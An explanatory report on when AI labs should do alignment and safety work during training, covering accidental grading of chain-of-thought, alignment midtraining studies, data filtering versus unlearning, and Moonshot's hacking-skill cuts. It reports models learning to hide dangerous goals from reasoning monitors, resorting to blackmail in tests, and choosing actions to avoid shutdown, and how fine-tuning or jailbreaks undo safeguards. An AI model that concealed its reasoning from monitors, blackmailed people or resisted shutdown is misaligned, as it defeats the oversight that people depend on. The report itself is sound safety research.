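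Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, examined OpenAI's case in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning.) The affected grader scored about 1.5% of attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI did not repeat that model's training, but it did repeat the training of a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found that its reasoning was just as easy to monitor by the company's usual measure. Redwood Research mostly agreed that serious damage was unlikely, but noted that the measure could miss a rare change. For example, a model that had mentioned a dangerous goal in one attempt out of a thousand might have learned not to mention it.

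Preventing the mistake might have taken very little work. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* guesses that noticing the fault in the models before Mythos Preview should have taken one person a few hours, and that setting up a fairly reliable check would have taken a couple of person-weeks, though it calls these guesses wild speculation. Simple arithmetic shows that someone who looks at 100 random examples has only a 0.02% chance of missing a fault that affects 8% of all examples. An earlier Anthropic error affected fewer than one example in 10,000, so the same inspection would have had at most a 1% chance of finding it. For rare errors like this, Redwood Research suggests an automatic test that changes the reasoning in a sample of attempts and checks whether the score changes too.

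If the check costs $20,000 and repeating the affected training costs $10 million, the check is worthwhile when it has more than a 0.2% chance of preventing a repeat. But a lab may decide to keep the faulty model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April. The harm from finding the fault late is then mostly a loss of confidence in what the model writes, which is hard to measure in dollars.

### Are late software repairs more expensive?

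These faults came from ordinary programming errors, and software engineers have long argued about whether errors cost more to fix the later they are found. The best-known claim comes from Barry Boehm's *Software Engineering Economics* (1981), which presented data from large projects in which an error in the requirements could cost about 100 times as much to fix after delivery as at the start. Boehm and Victor Basili repeated the figure in 2001, but put the ratio nearer 5 for small, noncritical systems. They added that good design can lower the ratio even in large systems by confining most repairs to small, separate parts of the program.

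In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2017), Menzies and colleagues tested the common belief that problems take more effort to fix the longer they are left, using records from 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. The teams had logged when they introduced each problem, when they removed it and how long the repair took. Late repairs did not consistently take much more effort than early ones. All the teams used the same disciplined method, with frequent reviews, so the result may not apply to badly run projects or to much larger ones. Menzies and colleagues accept that late repairs may still take more effort in some kinds of project.

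The two findings are compatible if the cost of fixing a mistake depends on how much other work was built on it. A wrong requirement may affect thousands of lines of code, whereas a single wrong line may be fixable without changing anything else if it sits in a separate part of the program. Comparing average costs can also mislead, because errors found late may differ from those reviewers catch early.

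Fixing the program that trains a model doesn't fix a model it has already trained. An engineer may need only a small edit to the program to hide the reasoning from the grader, and the study of 171 projects gives little reason to think that this edit becomes much harder with time. But Boehm and Basili's remedy of separate parts doesn't help much with a model that is already trained, because engineers can't reliably find the parameters responsible for the fault and change only those.

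Further training can still repair some faults without starting over. Anthropic believes that its models' tendency to resort to blackmail in tests came from pretraining, and that later training didn't suppress it enough. The company spent several months developing a remedy, which used new training data quite unlike the test. That is slow in an industry where a lab may train another base model in the meantime, but much faster than replacing a culvert.

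### What outlasts a single model

The same error exposed the reasoning of three Claude models (Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview) to the scoring code. The error was in the training environments, which are the simulated tasks and scoring programs that a lab uses for reinforcement learning. A lab collects many environments and reuses them, so replacing the model does not remove a fault in them. Inspecting training environments early is therefore a better investment than the short life of a single model would suggest.

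Training data can also pass faults from one model to the next. Early in Mythos Preview's training, Anthropic used transcripts from earlier models, which had been similarly trained on transcripts from still earlier ones. Some models further back in this chain had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their written reasoning. Redwood Research worries that this will make faults hard to remove from future models. A lab could discard the old transcripts, but it would need another source of good examples. Railways had a somewhat similar problem with old track gauges, but a lab owns the whole system and can decide to change it.

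Models now also do much of the work of making their successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes AI systems taking on a growing share of development, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. A faulty model could therefore pass on its mistakes through the code it writes as well as through its transcripts. People may catch the mistakes before the next training run if they check that work carefully, but they have more to check each time the share rises.

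A lab may keep an architecture, the basic plan of the neural network, for several generations of models. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which lets it work outside the step-by-step reasoning of most models. Such a network generally passes information through some of its layers repeatedly before it produces the next word, so it can do more of its work without writing anything down. The architecture is an integral feature, so if it made a model's reasoning too hard to follow, a lab would probably have to repeat pretraining with a different design and rewrite whatever software it had built for the old one.

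Readable reasoning can also carry over from one model to the next or gradually disappear, because it depends on the architecture, the data and the graders. It works like provision, since it makes later faults cheaper to find. A ban on grading the reasoning may not be enough to keep it readable. Redwood Research notes that training a model's final answers can also change how it reasons. It thinks this effect and training on earlier models' outputs may well matter more than the small amount of accidental grading at OpenAI. A lab that monitors models through their written reasoning should therefore test whether each new model's reasoning is still informative before other safeguards rely on it.

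Customers can keep an old model in service longer than the lab planned. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users within days because many of them complained. OpenAI did not retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT until February 2026. Companies that build products on a model have a more practical reason to object, since they must retest their own instructions and software after a change. A lab can reduce this problem by announcing a retirement date early and giving customers time to test the replacement. Until customers switch, any fault the lab left to fix in the next model continues to affect them.

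## At which stage of training alignment work costs least

A lab that leaves a fault for its next model still has to decide at which stage of that model's training to deal with it. The choice affects how much the lab spends on computing, how much general ability the model may lose, and how easily the lab can revise a safety measure later, since changing one means repeating all the training that came after it. A stage that is better in one of these ways can be worse in another.

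### Computing and the freedom to revise

Tice and colleagues used language models to write millions of documents, such as news articles and stories, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and behaves well. They tested base models on questions with two possible actions, where the misaligned action would typically help an AI gain resources or avoid being shut down. Base models trained without the documents chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for those trained on them throughout pretraining and midtraining. On questions with no matching documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%.

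Other versions of the model received the documents later. One received them only in midtraining. Another was the finished base model trained on 1 billion more tokens, half of them new documents and half repeated from midtraining. After identical post-training, the model that received documents throughout chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the one that received them only at the end, which used about a tenth as much of the new text.

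The token counts and the 20,000 chip-hours for each base model allow a rough estimate of the computing at each stage:

| When the model read the documents | New text, in tokens | Extra chip-hours if the documents are right the first time | Chip-hours to try different documents | Average score on ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 200 | 20,000 | 45% |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 20 | 2,000 | 47% |
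| After midtraining | 0.5 billion | 40 | 200 | 47% |
| Never | 0 | 0 | n/a | 49% |

Trying different documents also means repeating post-training, which takes roughly 150 hours whichever version the lab chooses. These figures exclude the cost of writing the documents.

Starting early adds only about 1% to the computing needed if the lab gets the documents right at the first attempt. If it needs five attempts, starting early takes about 100,000 hours of computing, compared with about 21,000 for starting late, when the lab trains one base model and revises only the end of training. If a training run costs $200 million and half of that goes to pretraining, each new attempt from the start would cost at least $100 million.

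A lab can reduce this cost by testing its documents on small models first, if results on small models predict results on large ones. It can also restart training from a copy of the model saved before the measure began.

### What an early start adds to safety

The difference between 13.2% and 15.2% is a weak basis for choosing a stage, because the early version also had ten times as much text and Tice and colleagues could afford only one run of each. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) provides a stricter comparison because its early and late models learned from exactly the same text.

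Minder and colleagues trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. Before training, another model inserted a short comment into about a tenth of the documents. Each comment is written in the first person, as if by an assistant judging what it has just read against a written list of values, which Minder and colleagues call a constitution. The comments average 53 tokens and add only 0.55% to the text. One model was trained on the comments throughout pretraining and another only in midtraining, and both then had the same post-training.

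The early model followed the constitution more closely. It also chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the late model on moral dilemmas that the training had never targeted. The late model did no better on these dilemmas than a model that had never seen the comments. But it resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers despite safety training, at least as well as the early model.

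The late version in this experiment would add substantially to the computing, by about a tenth according to the paper's token counts, because the model had to reread the documents around the comments to see them in context. Minder and colleagues did this to keep the comparison fair. A lab that only wanted a late measure could use far fewer documents.

Timing may have mattered more here than for Tice and colleagues because the comments didn't resemble the test dilemmas, while Tice and colleagues' documents showed AIs in situations like those in many of their test questions. If that is the reason, late training is good enough for situations a lab can describe in advance, and early training is more useful for the rest. This is only a guess, since the two studies differ in many other ways.

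The 19-point gap was about 4 points when Minder and colleagues used a smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens. A lab that had experimented only at that size would have concluded that timing hardly mattered. But two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and even the larger model is very small by commercial standards. The researchers also had to measure choices by the probability the model assigned to each option, because models this small often hedge or refuse when they answer freely.

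Safety work can start early in training without starting at the first token. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, and introduced safety measures at the outset, after 20% of the tokens or after 60%. Before that point, a model trained only on text that had passed a safety check. From then on, its training data also included material made from harmful web pages, either rewritten to explain why the content was dangerous or turned into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. A fourth model trained only on safe text to the end.

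Sam and colleagues first tested the models with ordinary sampling, in which the program picks each token at random from the few most likely. The safest models, both before and after post-training, were those whose safety measures began 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining. They then trained the models further on school math problems, which can weaken safety even though they are unrelated to it. After that, starting the measures at about 20% worked best. The least safe base model was the one trained only on safe text. Sam and colleagues suggest that models may learn safety more thoroughly once they have a general grasp of language, but they didn't test this.

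The amount of safety material also varied in this experiment. A model that started on it 60% of the way through training had 240 billion tokens left, compared with 600 billion for one that started at the beginning. Sam and colleagues reply that quantity alone can't explain the results, because more material did not consistently make the models safer. That is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out that the model with the earliest start had too much of the material. Separating the effect of timing from the effect of amount would require giving every model the same amount, as Minder and colleagues did.

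If starting safety measures 20% of the way through pretraining and starting them at 60% are about equally safe, the later start is cheaper. A lab that saved a copy of the model when the measures began and then wants to change them has to repeat 40% of pretraining instead of 80%.

Midtraining can also do better than post-training with the same material. In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter model write out its reasoning about harmful and harmless requests, covering what the user wanted, the relevant facts and the likely consequences. When they fine-tuned the base model on this reasoning, harmful requests succeeded 22.8% of the time, the same as with ordinary fine-tuning data. When they used it for midtraining instead, the rate fell to 7.5%, and fine-tuning afterwards lowered it to 5.4%.

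Both versions started from the same finished base model, so the gain may come more from the training method than from its timing. In midtraining, for example, the model learns to predict every token, including the user's question, while in fine-tuning it usually learns to predict only the answer. Either way, a lab could get this benefit without changing pretraining, and the full recipe uses only about 200 million tokens.

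### Warning tags as provision

Sam and colleagues also tested inserting a warning tag at random points in harmful documents, at about 5% of the possible positions, so that the model learned to predict the tag near harmful text. Like empty conduit in a new garage, the tags cost very little to add and are mainly useful later. When the finished model answers a request, a search program can develop ten possible continuations in parallel and repeatedly discard the half in which the tag is most likely to come next.

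With this search, the safest model was usually the one trained with tags from the beginning. The exception was an attack in which a program looked for strings of characters that would make the model stop refusing. Against that attack, models whose tags were introduced 20% or 60% of the way through training were safer.

Adding the search later takes up to ten times as much computing for every answer, for as long as the lab uses it, because the search develops ten continuations. It also made the early models slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests. Still, a lab that thinks it may want such a search should put the tags in early. If it never uses the search, it will have lost little but also gained little, since under ordinary sampling the start at 0% was usually not the safest.

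O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried a different kind of provision, meant to protect a model from bad examples that a lab fails to remove from its post-training data. In midtraining, they taught a 120-billion-parameter model an invented word for a quarantine mode, in which AIs misbehave so that researchers can study them. They then fine-tuned the model on dangerous medical, financial and sports advice, with the invented word in the model's instructions. They hoped the model would connect the bad advice with the quarantine and behave normally outside it.

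This partly worked. Without the word in its instructions, the model gave dangerous advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had the same instructions but no special midtraining. O'Brien and colleagues also tested a much cheaper measure late in training. They fine-tuned another model with a plain instruction saying it was an assistant that gives harmful advice, then removed the instruction. That model gave dangerous advice less often than the midtrained one and did about equally well on broader tests. The midtrained model had an advantage only in some of the reinforcement learning experiments, where its results were more consistent from run to run.

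The midtraining was also hard to get right. The recipe that O'Brien and colleagues had tuned for the 120-billion-parameter model did not work reliably on a 30-billion-parameter model and had mixed results on a 550-billion-parameter one. Using six times as many documents made the dangerous advice more common. Telling the model that it was in "simulation" mode raised the rate from 21% to 43%, even without the invented word. The later addition was already cheap in this case, so preparing for it earlier could save little.

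### How much ability each stage costs

In Tice and colleagues' experiment, adding documents throughout training lowered average ability by 4 points, and adding them late lowered it by 2. The differences on individual tests were larger but partly cancelled out in the averages. On easy science questions, the version with documents throughout training scored 11 points below the untreated model, and the late versions scored 2 points below it. On a broad test of knowledge, the late versions lost 6 points and the version with documents throughout lost 2. With only one run of each version, some of these differences are probably due to chance.

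Sam and colleagues found that ability changed in the opposite direction. Their model with the earliest start scored 37.2% on average, compared with 36.7% for a start at 20% and 35.6% for one at 60%. But all their models began with text selected for safety, so there was no untreated model to compare them with. Their figures show how the loss of ability from alignment work might vary with when the work starts, but not how large the loss is. Minder and colleagues report that their early comments left general ability intact, while the midtraining versions lost a little at the larger size, perhaps by chance.

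Zhao and colleagues even measured a gain in ability. After fine-tuning on an equal mix of safety and general examples, their 4-billion-parameter model scored 74.9% on ability tests with midtraining and 65.6% without it. The safety content may not have caused this gain, because only about a quarter of the midtraining prompts were unsafe. The rest taught the model to reason about ordinary problems, which a lab would want to do anyway. When Zhao and colleagues used only unsafe prompts, no harmful request succeeded, but the model refused many more harmless ones and its ability scores fell. It is therefore hard to separate the effect of safety training on ability from the benefit of the general training that comes with it.

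Apart from that gain, most of these average differences are between 1 and 4 points, and the studies' results differ on which stage reduces a model's ability more. A lab therefore has little reason to prefer one stage to another on the basis of lost ability.

In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did find a much larger loss. They gave standard post-training to SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose developers had built safety into pretraining with the same kinds of material that Sam and colleagues used. SafeLM then averaged only 27.4% on three ability tests, far below an ordinary model of the same design. But SafeLM was pretrained on about 1 trillion tokens and the ordinary model on roughly 11 trillion, so safety may account for only a small part of the gap.

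#### Copying early safety into other models

SafeLM's main advantage is that its safety survives later training unusually well. Shang and colleagues wanted that advantage without SafeLM's weaker ability, so they used SafeLM to teach the ordinary model. The ordinary model wrote answers to safety prompts, and at each token the training moved its probabilities closer to SafeLM's at the same point. The ordinary model therefore learned from corrections to its own mistakes instead of copying finished answers.

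The student scored 48.2% on the ability tests. Shang and colleagues then trained it further on math problems, which raised the success rate of harmful requests by 5.0 percentage points, compared with 11.6 points for a model that had learned safety only in post-training. The method also improved 3-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models from another family, so the teacher can be smaller than the student.

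If this works for much larger models, a lab could pay for safety pretraining once, in a small model, and add the result to its large models late. That would make the retrofit much cheaper and weaken the case for treating every large model from the start. But the largest student so far had 8 billion parameters, and the tests mainly measured whether models refuse harmful requests. Values like those in Minder and colleagues' dilemmas may be harder to copy.

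### When later training undoes early work

A state that widens a highway may have to knock down the noise wall beside it. Later training can similarly remove an early safety measure from a model, but possibly without anyone noticing.

*Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) shows how little alignment training can be needed. It builds on work by Li and colleagues on "Model Spec midtraining", in which documents about the rules a model should follow changed what it learned from later examples. Baines and colleagues invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. They midtrained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about a charter that tells clerks to choose crews by qualifications and fair turns, regardless of price. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest,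 so following the charter and saving money explained the examples equally well.

When Baines and colleagues tested the model on cases where the two motives conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time. They then repeated the fine-tuning after changing 164 of the examples (2%) so that the clerk chose a cheaper crew against the charter's rules. The resulting model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

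The midtraining probably worked at first because the original examples were consistent with either motive, so the documents determined which one the model learned. The 164 changed examples determined the motive directly, by showing what the clerk does when the two conflict. The model retained what it had learned about the charter from the documents. In conversation, it still recited the charter and stated a preference for rules over profit about as often as before. A lab that checked its early work only by asking the model about its values would have found nothing wrong. Labs have to test the model's behavior, and test it again after each later stage.

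Midtraining was also only partly effective for rules that the later examples never showed. The largest model followed such rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had not read about the charter, an improvement but not one a lab could rely on. These results come mostly from one invented task, usually with one run per condition, and Baines and colleagues expect that large labs have better methods than theirs.

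Later training that leaves out safety can do less damage than training that contradicts it. After Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned their 4-billion-parameter models on general examples alone, harmful requests succeeded 7.6% of the time with safety midtraining and 13.6% without it. In reinforcement learning, training on general tasks alone, rather than a mix of safety and general tasks, lowered safety by 1.4 points in the midtrained model and 13.2 points in the model without safety midtraining.

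Not all early safety text lasted this well. Zhao and colleagues also midtrained some models on Tice and colleagues' documents or on the material behind SafeLM. After fine-tuning on general examples alone, these models were less safe than models of the same size with no midtraining, with success rates of 14.5% and 17.3% at 4 billion parameters. The comparison is not quite fair, because the models were fine-tuned on answers written by different models. Still, it suggests that an early measure can lose all its value if nothing later supports it.

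#### The price of protection

Protecting early alignment work can take little extra training. When Minder and colleagues trained their finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples, the success rate of one set of jailbreaks rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. Models that had started alignment training early were no less vulnerable than the others, although they kept their lead on values. Mixing 3,000 of the original safety examples into the chemistry data brought the rate back to about 2%, and the models regained most of what they had lost on values. A lab that skips this step saves 5% of a short training stage but may lose much of the benefit of its earlier alignment work.

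The early comments' advantage on the dilemmas also depended on post-training, where the answers had to be in the same voice and reflect the same constitution. With ordinary answers to the same prompts, most of the advantage was lost. A lab that uses an early measure of this kind therefore still has to pay for late work.

A lab can't protect its work in this way when somebody else does the later training. Customers may fine-tune a model on their own data, and anyone can retrain one whose weights are public. Early safety training is worth more in these cases if it lasts longer. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) compared models that learned to reflect on safety only in post-training with models that learned it in pretraining as well. Harmless fine-tuning did little damage to either. Fine-tuning meant to remove the safety training quickly erased the habit in models that had learned it only in post-training,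 but it lasted better in models that had also learned it in pretraining.

### What labs report about larger models

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic has used the methods it describes for every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic first trains the base model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. It then fine-tunes the model on carefully written conversations and finishes with reinforcement learning in varied settings. Even the first step starts from an existing base model, so Anthropic can revise that step without repeating general pretraining.

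In one experiment, the documents and stories reduced how often a model resorted to blackmail in a test from 65% to 19%. Improvements from the documents and fine-tuning also lasted through reinforcement learning. However, the reinforcement learning tasks in that experiment were meant to make the model less harmful, so they supported the earlier training.

The quality of the examples added late in training mattered more than their number. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 85 million tokens of situations resembling their tests for blackmail, sabotage and framing people for crimes, which reduced misbehavior from 22% to about 1%. They got the same improvement from 3 million tokens of quite different examples, in which the AI advises a person who faces an ethical dilemma. When they left out the last step in writing that advice, in which a model revised each answer to fit the constitution,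 the misbehavior rate was 19%. They found this only by trying many versions, and they say they used fine-tuning for most of these experiments because it was easier to repeat. A lab that had to repeat pretraining for each version would have tried far fewer.

OpenAI had less success with midtraining. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a test on a model about the size of o4-mini, using 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents. OpenAI trained one version on documents about AIs that behave well, another on documents about AIs that misbehave, and a third on neither. It then trained all three in math, coding and reasoning, with no safety training. General ability was about the same in all three.

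On multiple-choice questions like those of Tice and colleagues, the version trained on documents about good behavior did best. In more realistic conversations, the two kinds of documents mostly led to similar results. On tasks where the model acts on its own, neither version differed clearly on average from the one trained without the documents. This agrees with Baines and colleagues' finding that the effects of midtraining fade when later stages don't reinforce them. It doesn't contradict Anthropic's results, because Anthropic used different documents and added safety training afterwards.

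OpenAI chose midtraining because it is "easier to derisk" than changes to pretraining, which makes labs more likely to adopt it. OpenAI also acknowledged that the effects of earlier measures might last better through reinforcement learning. Three months later, its researchers reported good results from work late in training. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for beneficial behavior in realistic scenarios. The model's scores improved on dozens of tests, including in areas outside the training, and the gains held up when people pushed it to misbehave.

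Both companies describe doing alignment work at stages they can repeat without training a new base model. Neither account includes a comparison with safety training that starts at the first token of a full-size model. If the advantage Minder and colleagues found keeps growing with scale, a full-size model would gain the most from an early start, but it would also be the most expensive to retrain if the lab had chosen the wrong values.

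## Removing dangerous knowledge before training, or blocking it afterwards

A model with good values can still be dangerous if it knows something like how to make a virus more infectious, because somebody may trick it or retrain it. A lab can keep such knowledge out of the model by filtering, or removing the relevant text from the training data. It can also let the model learn the knowledge and then try unlearning, a short extra round of training meant to suppress it. Or it can leave the model unchanged and add a deployment safeguard.

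### Filtering documents

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested filtering weapons-related biology out of training data, using harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous ones. The models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, both the same as in Tice and colleagues' recipe.

The filter has two steps. A program searches each document for words on a list, such as "pathogen", and keeps any document with fewer than two of them, which is about 92% of the total. A small language model then selects which of the rest to remove. This second step used 0.83% as much computing as training the new model. Filtering the same text takes the same amount of computing whatever the new model's size, so the share would be about 0.06% for a model with 100 billion parameters.

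The filter took up more of the chips' time than that figure suggests. The whole filtering run occupied 80 H100 chips for about a day and a half, or roughly 2,900 chip-hours. That is about 14% of the chip-hours needed for each of Tice and colleagues' base models. Ordinary processors did the keyword search, so the H100s may have been idle for much of the run.

The pretraining data for both main filtered models went through only the keyword step, which removed 8.4% of the documents. For one of the models, the midtraining data also went through the second step, which kept nearly half of the documents that the keywords had flagged. So the keyword list removes a lot of harmless science along with the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues still found no loss of ability on unrelated subjects, although standard tests could miss a gap in a narrow area.

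At first, unlearning suppressed the knowledge about as well as filtering, but it held up less well when the researchers trained the models further. The filtered models' protection lasted through 10,000 steps (each a single adjustment of the parameters) and about 300 million tokens of text on the missing subject. Earlier protections added after training had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Even training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid the unlearning, so a customer could remove that protection by accident. The same articles did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

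Ten thousand steps is not a large obstacle in absolute terms, since this training took only about 34 chip-hours. O'Brien and colleagues think a shortage of good training material would hold an attacker back more than a shortage of computing power. Their harmless stand-in documents and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that somebody gives it. A filtered model answered well when researchers gave it the relevant passage. Adding unlearning helped, but no combination of methods withstood both further training and supplied passages. On a hosted model, this weakness could be useful. A lab could keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model and put it in a restricted library that only vetted biologists could use with it.

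The researchers tried to strengthen the filter by adding documents containing false biology to midtraining. This brought no clear benefit, and training the filtered models on these documents often raised their scores.

These results seem to conflict with those of Sam and colleagues, whose least safe base model was the one trained only on safe text. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that the effect of filtering depends on what the filter removes. A precise scientific fact appears in few documents, so a model that never sees them has little chance to learn it. But a model doesn't need special knowledge to be abusive or to go along with a harmful request, and it may learn to refuse better if it has seen examples of what to refuse. This hypothesis fits both sets of results.

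### Filtering single words

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered medical knowledge from training data as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to be dangerous. If an article about growing vegetables mentions food poisoning in one sentence, a filter that works on whole articles must either discard the harmless text or keep the medical sentence. They avoided this by replacing only the medical tokens with a placeholder.

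At the largest size, this filtering left the model as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents only left it as bad as one trained with about 1/30. Both methods had a larger effect on larger models.

The small program that labels the tokens uses a small fraction of the compute needed for pretraining. The token-filtered models lost a little ability in biology, the subject closest to medicine, and had no detectable loss in other subjects. Filtering tokens also made it easier to teach a model when to refuse. After being trained to refuse medical questions, a token-filtered model refused them about twice as often as an unfiltered one and still answered ordinary questions. A model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

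Rathi and Radford then compared filtering with unlearning by retraining each model on medical text until it was as good as an unfiltered one. At 1.8 billion parameters, the token-filtered model needed 13 times as much text as the unlearned model, while the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much. Filtering's advantage over unlearning grew with model size, even though larger models needed less retraining relative to the computing used to pretrain them, whichever method had protected them.

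### Suppressing knowledge while the model learns

A filter can't remove everything, and a model can learn some medicine from text that is mostly about something else. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, therefore combined filtering with suppression during pretraining. They removed the documents with the most medical content, which made up 20% of the tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents to make the model worse at predicting them. If all steps are the same size, the extra steps add about 2% to the computation.

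They compared this method with filtering alone, with token filtering, and with filtering followed by a common form of unlearning. That form of unlearning scrambles the model's internal activity when it reads medical text and tries to leave the rest unchanged. It used as much medical text as the suppression steps did. These are the results for models with about 1 billion parameters, where a higher loss means that the model gave less probability to correct answers:

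| Method | Added loss, general subjects | Added loss, biology | Added loss, medicine | Medical text needed to undo it, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.03 | 0.44 | 1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | 0.12 | 1.01 | 3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.16 | 1.13 | 4.69 | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering with suppression (DETER) | 0.16 | 0.59 | 4.09 | 2.09 million |

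Unlearning damaged medical knowledge the most at first, but DETER's effect took about 14 times as much text to undo. DETER also did about half as much damage to biology knowledge. Undoing DETER took 20 times as much text as undoing filtering alone at this model size, but only three times as much in a model with 113 million parameters.

The protection is still weak. Even 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the model's pretraining data, and every method failed within the retraining that Glarou and Jaggi tried. When they continued past that point, the token-filtered models caught up with DETER on medical questions. These figures can't be compared with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because Glarou and Jaggi counted tokens only until a model predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered one, while O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their models could answer questions.

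A lab has to filter the data first, but it can decide on suppression later. In a model with 521 million parameters, starting suppression 60% of the way through pretraining gave slightly more protection than starting it at the beginning, though it did more damage to the model's knowledge of biology.

### Does missing information explain the protection?

The usual explanation for filtering's durability is that unlearning only hides knowledge, while a filtered model never had it and has to learn it from scratch. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, proving that a model's lack of information doesn't by itself guarantee slow relearning. In one mathematical example, a model contains no information about the target but still learns it in a single step.

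The same model can be written with different parameter values, much as 6 × 4 and 8 × 3 give the same product. Both versions give the same answers, but further training can change one of them faster than the other. Rosati and colleagues rewrote the *Deep Ignorance* models in this way and retrained them briefly on test questions:

| Model | Correct on questions used in retraining | Correct on new questions |
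|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original form | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, slower form | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered, original form | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, faster form | 69.3% | 54.0% |

The filtered model's faster form caught up with the unfiltered model on the questions it had practiced. The unfiltered model's slower form did slightly worse than the original filtered model on new questions, even though its training data was intact. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may offer little or no resistance to retraining after accounting for the model's form.

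That conclusion seems too strong for these results. A model can memorize the questions it practices, so new questions are a better test of knowledge, and on those the filtered model still trailed by six points. Its faster form closed only about 60% of the original gap. With three runs of each version, the remaining six points could be due to chance, but the results don't show that the gap is zero. The retraining was also much shorter than the 10,000 steps in the original study.

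The paper does show that withstanding a given number of steps of one kind of retraining does little to guarantee that a model will withstand another kind, so a lab that plans to publish a model shouldn't treat 10,000 steps as a safety margin. The dispute matters less for a hosted model, because its users can't freely change its parameters. Nobody disputes that the filtered models contain less dangerous knowledge before retraining.

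### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Beijing lab Moonshot AI tried removing knowledge from a commercial model. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company had noticed that the model was getting better at breaking into software as post-training increased. It traced the skill to security material in the midtraining data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. Before publishing the weights, it removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

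Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports results from Moonshot's own test of whether a model can exploit real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released model solved 81%, and its predecessor, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. The cuts therefore removed about 10 of the 57 percentage points that the new model would have gained over Kimi K3, and doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%. The difference might be larger on a harder test, because a model that already solves about 90% of the tasks has little room to score higher.

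Hacking is probably harder to filter out than biology because so much of it is ordinary programming. A good programmer has to understand how software fails, and an AI agent can try one approach after another until something works. The released model scored 65.7% on a general coding test, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%, so it kept most of the skills that hacking draws on. If O'Brien and colleagues are right that filtering works best on precise facts from a small set of documents, it should work poorly on hacking.

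Moonshot also made its cuts late, in midtraining and reinforcement learning. The model builds on Kimi K3, so it presumably kept whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining. The case therefore shows what a lab can achieve with late cuts, but not what filtering from the start of pretraining would have done. To find that out, Moonshot would have had to train a new base model with nearly 3 trillion parameters.

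The company's stated aim was only to avoid publishing a model that would advance the frontier of hacking ability, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). By its own count, DeepSeek's rival open model had already scored 85.7% on the same test, so the cuts denied attackers little that they couldn't get elsewhere. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), an outside evaluation by the British government's AI Security Institute, found that the released model did about as well in three simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had introduced in June. No earlier open model had reached that level.

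Removing hacking knowledge can also make a model less useful to defenders. Moonshot argues that open models help organizations find flaws in their own software, including old systems that few experts examine. A model that is worse at exploiting flaws may also be worse at finding them, and the published scores don't show how much worse.

### Safeguards around a hosted model

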